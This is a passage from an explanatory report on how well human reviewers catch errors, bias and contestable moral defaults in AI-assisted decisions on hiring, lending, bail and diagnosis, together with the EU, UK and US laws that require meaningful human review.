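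However, reviewers often did not follow the models. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, and as a group they earned no more with a model than without one. They relied on the models too little to benefit from the predictions, but enough to adopt the generic model's bias toward men.

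Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair model partly to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. The professionals had stated these preferences before choosing, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. But the preferences affected choices about as much when people worked alone, so the fair model neither increased the effect of personal bias, as the researchers had feared it might, nor reduced it.

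In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The pay in the experiment created a similar conflict. The generic models were more accurate (about 91% to 92%, against 84.5% for the fair ones, on data also used to build them), so a reviewer who ignored gender could expect to lose money. The results may therefore apply best to organisations that reward performance and do not penalise discrimination.

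The participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the model, and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. They believed they were better than a model at judging an applicant's particular situation. The experiment couldn't test this, because reviewers saw only the characteristics the model had already graded. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

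### Résumé screening with and without advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed a biased model much more closely. Their paper, *No Thoughts Just AI*, analyses 1,526 hiring scenarios that 528 people in the United States completed online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

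Participants first chose candidates without advice, then with recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI model. The table gives the estimated share of scenarios in which participants picked more white candidates than non-white ones.

| Candidates recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% | 54% |
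| Both white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was milder, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the model did. Even participants who thought the advice was poor followed it. For high-status jobs, advice that recommended only non-white candidates lowered these participants' chance of favouring white candidates by 44.6 percentage points.

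The result is strong evidence that discrimination can pass from a model to a reviewer, but it doesn't show that participants abandoned their own judgments. The candidates were equally good, so participants could use the advice to break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate. They also had little chance to notice a pattern, since each saw only one scenario with the most extreme bias. If an unbiased model picked two of the four qualified candidates at random, both would be white one time in six, so a reviewer can't tell discrimination from coincidence after seeing one such shortlist. An auditor could do so by examining a thousand shortlists.

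About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first appeared to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit a stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, by up to 13%. This is only a trend, because the interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. The estimates also pool scenarios with and without biased advice, so they don't show that the test helped people resist the model.

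The 90% in this experiment and the 55% in the European one measure obedience under different conditions. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave reviewers other reasons to choose between them. Advice may have the most influence when a reviewer has no other basis for choosing, which is also when a biased recommendation is hardest to recognise.

### Recruiters who could look beyond the model's list

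Recruiters in Denmark did better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could examine the list and then search for other candidates, or skip it and search on their own. On average they contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

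Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of women selected by the share of men selected, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Model alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the model's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
| – from the model's list | 0.791 |
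| – from their own later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters and the model together produced the most balanced selection, but recruiters chose which lists to examine, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy was to fill. So the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may come from the vacancies rather than the model. The evidence that recruiters improved on the model is firmer. For the vacancies where they examined the list, its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.791 for the people they contacted from it.

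It isn't clear how they did this, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers found that the balance improved as recruiters went from viewing CVs to opening them and then to contacting people, and they suggest closer scrutiny led to fairer choices. The recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and could add people the model had missed, while Wilson's participants had four minutes and five résumés.

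The ratios compare all the men and women with CVs online, regardless of their qualifications for a particular vacancy, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. The recruiters did not remove the imbalance. They were still more likely to contact men in 85% of job categories.

### Predictions and decisions about defendants

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to estimate, with or without a model's prediction, how likely defendants were to miss court or face a new arrest before trial. Participants who saw the prediction still did worse than the model alone, and they couldn't judge the model's accuracy or their own. The score's influence also differed by race, leading to higher estimates of risk for black defendants and lower estimates for white ones. Like the Kentucky judges who overrode lenient recommendations more often for black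 defendants, these participants could apply different standards to black and white defendants while using the same model.

Their second experiment distinguished people's predictions from the decisions that followed. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) involved 2,140 people, who decided either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans. Risk scores made their predictions more accurate but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the release decisions, people became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan decisions, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

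Nobody had told the participants to care more about risk. A score can look like a plain fact and still change how a reviewer weighs risk against other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or a borrower's need. It is less clear that scores affect officials in the same way, because the participants had no legal training and the judge in Dane County made much the same decisions with a risk assessment as without one.

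### Doctors given wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can give doctors an invented patient with a known diagnosis and see whether bad advice leads them away from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the older evidence, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

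Language models carry a similar risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations were unchanged, while the other's contained deliberate errors for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

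The physicians who received erroneous advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. They named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include three patients for whom both groups had sound advice, so the errors probably had a larger effect on the diagnoses of the other three.

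The trial had no group without advice, which makes the result harder to interpret. Some physicians may have abandoned a correct diagnosis for ChatGPT's wrong one. Others may never have known the answer and only lacked the help that the first group received. Both would lower the score, but only the physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis were misled.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it also gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because difficult cases mislead both doctors and models. The difference was not statistically significant. Doctors included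 the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a model that analyses images of lung tissue. Pathologists' answers matched a wrong prediction from the model 93 times. In 81 of those cases their unaided answer had already been wrong, and in the other 12 they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Counting all 93 matches as automation bias would have made it look almost eight times as common.

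Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure together in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, saw an answer from a language model called CORA with its sources, and could then change their own. Two rates describe how well they used the advice:

- The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a physician switched to CORA's answer, among cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right.
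- The resistance rate is the share of cases in which a physician kept the right answer, among cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong.

Someone who always followed the model would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse. The physicians adopted good advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted bad advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Readers can also use the published counts for all 736 decisions to calculate the results for the model alone and for a perfect reviewer who always sided with whichever was right.

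| Who decides | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| A perfect reviewer | 692 | 94.0% |

Physicians were more accurate with the model, CORA, than without it, but less accurate than CORA alone. Most of that shortfall came from physicians failing to adopt CORA's right answer, which happened 61 times. Automation bias, in which they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one, happened 17 times.

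When physicians judged that at least one of CORA's sources supported its answer, they adopted good advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they resisted bad advice only 34.8% of the time when they saw support, compared with 92% when they did not. The second comparison includes only 48 cases, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think that a source supported it. Still, the results are a reason for caution about reviews that only check whether a model has given reasons.

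Doctors can also reject sound advice on a large scale, and in one trial this mistake was more common than automation bias. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial in working clinics, examined 1,000 cases in which a language model had raised a red alert about a clinician's notes. A panel of experts judged 91.8% of the model's responses to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and ignored it in the rest. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

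The source of the advice may matter less than its quality. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label. Replacing a model with a human adviser would therefore not stop wrong advice from misleading doctors, although one human adviser reaches fewer patients than a model does.

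### Conditions under which review helped

Reviewers can correct a model when they have independent evidence to compare with its answer. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a medical language model called AMIE. They reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, such as a feature that wasn't in the heart scan report. The cardiologists usually identified these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model's help. A reviewer can check the scan report for an invented feature, but Wilson's participants had no comparable record to show that a recommendation was biased.

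In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. The second result, which supports the case for human review, is uncommon. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of models that give second medical opinions, summarises three randomised trials of physicians with AI. Some found that AI improved the physicians' performance, but none showed that physicians with a model reliably outperformed the model alone. This held in the most recent trial whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

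Reviewers also did better when warned about the particular case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six invented patients, and three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating supplied by three other language models. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the uncertainty range was 1.4 to 13.9 points.

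A warning had no such effect on the European professionals, even though they could see gender and nationality in the grades. The physicians had reason to act on a red light because they were trying to find the right diagnosis, while a recruiter whose pay depended on an applicant's performance had reason to accept a discriminatory grade if it seemed to predict well. Reviewers who notice a fault may still not correct it if their instructions or incentives favour leaving it alone.

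The Danish recruiters also had the advantage of being able to search for more candidates, instead of only accepting or rejecting those on the list. Time probably mattered too. The Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a claim were formally allowed to disagree, but they had none of the conditions that helped reviewers in these experiments.

### Reviewers and contestable moral defaults

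These experiments mostly test whether reviewers notice errors or discrimination, which researchers can score against a standard they set in advance. Hardly any have tested whether reviewers notice that a model has settled a moral question on which reasonable people disagree.

In the mortgage example, a loan officer might check the woman's file carefully for errors and discrimination, find neither, and sign the refusal in good conscience. The officer might never ask whether a foreclosure after a layoff should count so heavily.

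Some aids that help reviewers catch errors could make a model's moral default harder to notice. The physicians in Chanda's experiment were good at resisting a wrong answer when its sources didn't support it, but a model can support a contestable default with accurate facts. Ratings from other models may not help either. In the kidney experiments, most models left the choice between patients to chance, while about two thirds of people chose the patient without the harmful habit. If three such models rated a fourth, they would probably approve its answer, and the traffic light showing their ratings would stay green.

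Reviewers bring moral views to their work, as Virginia's judges apparently did when they gave young defendants shorter sentences than the scores implied. But an override can come from a considered view about blame or from a dislike of foreigners, and counting overrides doesn't show which. Other reviewers may not override the model at all. For example, if an employer has no policy on layoffs or career breaks, a reviewer who puts the company's interests first may treat the model's default as the policy.

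Green and Chen's second experiment comes closest to filling the gap, because it measured a change in how people weighed risk against other aims. It did not test whether they noticed the change or could correct it. To do either, participants who saw a score would have had to know how they would have decided without it.

A moral default can also take effect before the review begins. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters for *Resume-ing Control*. The recruiters generally believed they had the final say, but they also used language models to define job qualifications, write the criteria for scoring interviews and summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call the technology an "invisible architect" of hiring decisions. The interviews cover a small group of volunteers and can't show how many decisions the models changed. But they identify a problem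 that the experiments leave out, because in most experiments the researchers decided what information the reviewer would see. If a model summarises the woman's file as "foreclosure five years ago, now employed" and omits the layoff, the loan officer has no reason to look for an exception.

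## What the law requires of human review

No general law in the United States gives a refused borrower the right to have a person reconsider her application. The European Union has had such a right since 2018, but mainly for decisions that a machine makes alone. The right that Colorado plans to introduce in January 2027 would also cover decisions in which a person took part.

### Automated decisions under EU privacy law

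Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

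Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, lenders could try to avoid it by having an employee sign every refusal. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

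The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap further in December 2023. A German lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA declined to explain how it had weighted the applicant's data, and argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

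In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract. It held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

The European Commission proposed replacing Article 22's prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with a looser rule, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft by the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that it now goes to negotiation between the EU institutions. The existing text applies until they finish.

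A separate directive on consumer credit goes further than Article 22. It requires national laws to let a borrower ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the decision. Those laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive does not cover mortgages.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act lists hiring, credit scoring, emergency triage and assistance to judges among its high-risk uses. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

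Neither article applies to these uses yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private lender that installs a model in 2027 and keeps the same design could therefore use it for years without appointing an overseer under Article 26.

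Some duties already apply. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), organisations have had to meet transparency rules for AI that talks to users or reads their emotions since 2 August 2026. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system, including, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, decisions with a human in the loop. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

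The amendment also weakened a duty meant to help reviewers. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

Even if applied in full, Article 14 would not guarantee that a person looks at any particular application. A bank could comply by appointing an overseer who can stop a refusal, even if the refusal goes out when the overseer does nothing. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a switch rather than a gate. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, also criticise how the Act divides oversight between developers and users, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

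### The United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

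In return, organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define that phrase in detail, but organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also make regulations on what qualifies. A British borrower therefore has much the same remedies after a refusal as a German one, but less protection against receiving an automated refusal.

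### Reasons, audits and appeals in the United States

Federal law entitles a refused borrower to reasons, but not to human review. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. These rules apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

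New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not require employers to offer human review. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or can overrule a person's conclusion, so an employer whose recruiters give the score less weight can avoid the audit. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

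California's privacy regulator has adopted broader rules, with duties that begin on 1 January 2027. They cover larger businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Businesses must generally let people opt out, but they can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead. An employer need not offer either for hiring decisions if its tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

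Many borrowers will benefit little from California's rules because the state's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law covers. Colorado's law covers several kinds of data that California's rules leave out (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations*, 2026).

California's law on insurers' medical reviews, in force since January 2025, is much stricter. Only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary, and that professional must be competent in the clinical issue. An AI tool used in the review must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on group data. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the programme involved in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, likewise require insurers to consider the individual patient and have a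 suitable professional review a refusal.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing but may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give reasons for the sentence other than the score, and the report containing the score must include a warning about the score's limitations.

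### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). From 1 January 2027, it covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. It applies when a model "materially influences" the decision, for example by scoring or ranking an applicant, so an employer cannot avoid the law by having a recruiter make the final choice.

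After an unfavourable decision, the organisation has 30 days to explain what it decided and what role the model played. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The statute defines meaningful human review in unusual detail. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
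- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the model's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors.

The law has wide exceptions. An organisation must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. Most hospitals and many insurers are exempt from the review duty except when they act as employers. The law also excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise information. A language model that left the layoff out of its summary of a loan file would probably fall outside the law, as long as it gave no score or recommendation.

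Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030 an organisation will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of another full-time job.

Whether the law starts on time depends on the attorney general completing the necessary rules by 1 January, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the first draft of these rules would reinforce the reviewer's independence, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that it specifies who is qualified to review. A revised draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*,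 Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law in April 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could delay the law that replaced it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended. The federal government has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". The state had already repealed that ban, and the replacement law leaves discrimination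 to existing state law.

Connecticut has made smaller changes. Since July 2026, its amended privacy law has let people question the result of certain automated decisions and learn the reason where feasible, but they have a right to correct the data and have the case evaluated again only for housing decisions. The newer CART Act began to apply on 1 October 2026. Mills reports that it requires employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved, but this does not help rejected job applicants.

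### What counts as meaningful review

The rules agree most about authority. The table compares what they require of the person who reviews or oversees a decision.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | Required | All relevant data | Not specified |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Can disregard or reverse the output | Competence and training | Enough to interpret the output and know its limits | Not specified, but "support" required |
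| UK law | Must be "meaningful" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California privacy rules | Can change the decision | Can interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | Not specified |
| California law on medical reviews | Makes the decision | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | The patient's own record | No minimum per case |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Can approve, modify or override | Training | Primary evidence and the model's main factors | Not specified |

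None of these rules sets a minimum time for each case. A requirement to consider the evidence implies some minimum, which Cigna's doctors would surely not have met. But a reviewer with three minutes per file might or might not comply, and an outsider would find it hard to tell.

Compliance with Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output is also hard to verify. A reviewer who upholds 98% of refusals may be deferring to the model or carefully checking recommendations that are good. The only ways to tell are to examine how the reviewer handled individual files or to test the reviewer with planted mistakes.

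### One applicant in Frankfurt and Denver

Suppose the woman in the mortgage example applies to a bank in Frankfurt, whose loan officer routinely refuses anyone with a low score from a credit agency. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score is itself an automated decision. She can ask how the agency used her data, explain that she lost her house after a layoff, and contest the result before a person. If the agency or the bank ignores her rights, she can complain to the data protection authority or sue.

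If the officer had instead studied the applicant's file and independently decided to refuse her, Article 22 would not apply. The AI Act's oversight duties would not help her yet either, so she would have no right under these laws to have the decision reviewed.

In Denver, assuming the Colorado law takes effect, she would receive the specific reasons that federal law requires and an explanation of the model's role. She could request a human review in both situations, because the model influenced the refusal even if an officer agreed with it. The reviewer would have to consider available primary evidence, which could include proof of the layoff. But the lender might argue that a review was not commercially reasonable. If the lender refused a review, she could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under this law.

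The law doesn't guarantee her a different answer in either place. Either reviewer could accept everything in her letter and still refuse her because the lender counts every foreclosure against an applicant for seven years. That review would be lawful, but it would leave the moral default unchanged.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green thinks laws requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a model's mistakes and deciding when to override it. People are mostly unable to do this. A promise of oversight then lets officials justify adopting a flawed system that they otherwise couldn't. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor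 can blame the employee who failed to stop it.

The experiments on reviewers support the first part of this argument, though not in every setting, since some recruiters and doctors improved on a model's results. The laws give some support to the second part. Under Article 22, New York's audit law and California's privacy rules, adding a person to the decision can free an organisation from other duties. If that person contributes little, the applicant has less protection overall.

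Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may rely too heavily on a model or lack time and knowledge, but they see purposes for oversight besides catching errors, including accountability. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot pay compensation, so somebody has to answer for what it does. Green's point still partly applies, because naming an overseer as the responsible person is how blame shifts to someone with little control. The accountability argument is stronger if the law holds the organisation liable. Colorado's statute does so for discrimination, dividing fault between the developer and the organisation that used the model.

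Their other purpose is empathy. They describe a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems or siblings to care for, and extends a deadline. A fixed standard would have penalised the student. Here the reviewer only needs to listen to facts the model never had, not detect a flaw in the model. Empathy is therefore the stronger answer to Green, but it supports a particular kind of review, in which the affected person can speak and the reviewer is free to act on what they hear. A supervisor watching a screen of scores provides no hearing, and if the insurers' appeals are any guide, few people will get a hearing that they must request themselves.

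### Laws that do settle the moral question

Most of these laws deal with discrimination, accuracy or procedure. A lender can comply with all of them while holding a layoff against an applicant for as long as it likes. California's law on medical reviews comes closer to addressing rigidity because it requires insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, but it doesn't specify how much weight they should give a slow recovery.

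Occasionally the law sets the standard itself. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act bars credit agencies from reporting most bad debts after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, though the limits don't apply to reports for loans of $150,000 or more. In a second case against the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that it could not keep records of discharged insolvencies longer than Germany's public register, which deletes them after six months. SCHUFA had been keeping them for three years. The Court reasoned that a discharge is meant to let people take part in economic life again.

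That time limit answers a moral question about how long a past failure should count, and it binds every agency and every model that uses their data. Borrowers benefit even if no reviewer notices their case. But the limit is uniform. The American one treats a debt that followed a layoff the same as one that followed reckless spending, so a borrower who wants the difference to count still needs an exception or a person with the authority to make one.

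## Review procedures that have been proposed and how to test them

A person with authority to make an exception can help the woman in the mortgage example only if her file reaches them and they notice that the layoff matters. Researchers have proposed procedures for each stage, from before a lender adopts a model to after the lender refuses an applicant, but most have had little testing in practice. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that independent evaluations of human oversight had mostly used simulated conditions.

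### Writing down the policy and testing the model against it

An organisation can start by settling the moral question itself. A lender might decide that a foreclosure counts for three years if the applicant documents that a layoff caused it, and for seven years otherwise. People can still dispute that rule, but a loan officer can check whether a refusal follows it. Without the rule, an officer who dislikes a refusal has only a personal opinion to set against the model's moral default.

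Explicit guidance can also change what models do. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. If a family received help, the records show how the child fared with that help, so a risk model trained on them may wrongly rate a similar child who gets no help as low risk. With no guidance, the five newest language models handled this correctly in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption behind it and the method, 99% to 100% of responses were correct.

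Their test concerned a technical question with an accepted answer, and a moral policy leaves more to interpretation. The policy probably has to be specific, since telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not change its rulings in the war crimes appeal. The organisation should check the model's decisions as well as its explanations. In 57% of their child-welfare responses without guidance, the newest models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not solve it in the code.

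Organizations that ask a model to help write the policy may adopt the model's preferences as their own. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI assistant's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, such as which outcome to measure. A lender could adopt a model's moral default in the same way.

The next step is to test the model on contested cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) puts a dilemma to a model as many times as there are human answers and compares the results:

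gap = |share of people who find the action acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|

Suppose 60 of 100 people think a layoff should shorten the waiting period after a foreclosure, and the model gives that answer 98 times out of 100. Its usual answer matches the majority view, but the gap of 0.38 between the two proportions shows that its answers leave out most of the disagreement.

A small gap can also mislead. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), some smaller models' moral indecision seems to be random variation rather than recognition that a case is hard. A lender can check for this by changing the cause of the foreclosure. If the answers stay split 60 to 40 whatever the cause, the model isn't responding to the circumstances.

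Models may also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models matched the majority's moral verdict 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another, but the models and the people relied on different moral grounds. A lender's tests should therefore include cases where those grounds point to different decisions. Further training on people's choices cannot replace such tests, since in the kidney experiments it did not make models hesitate over the same cases as people.

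### Abstention and the limits of a model's doubt

Once the model is in use, the organisation has to decide which cases a person will review. One method is to let the model abstain. *GLiDE* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The organisation can send every case below a set confidence threshold to a person, or developers can train the model to answer "I don't know". *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) favours training, combined with a threshold, because requiring a yes or no answer in every case can hide the model's uncertainty.

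Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A model that decides 800 of 1,000 applications and gets 40 of them wrong has 80% coverage and 5% selective risk.

Neither form of abstention will catch a contested case if the model is confident in its moral default. A scoring model's uncertainty concerns what will happen, not what should count. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure it by entropy:

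H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

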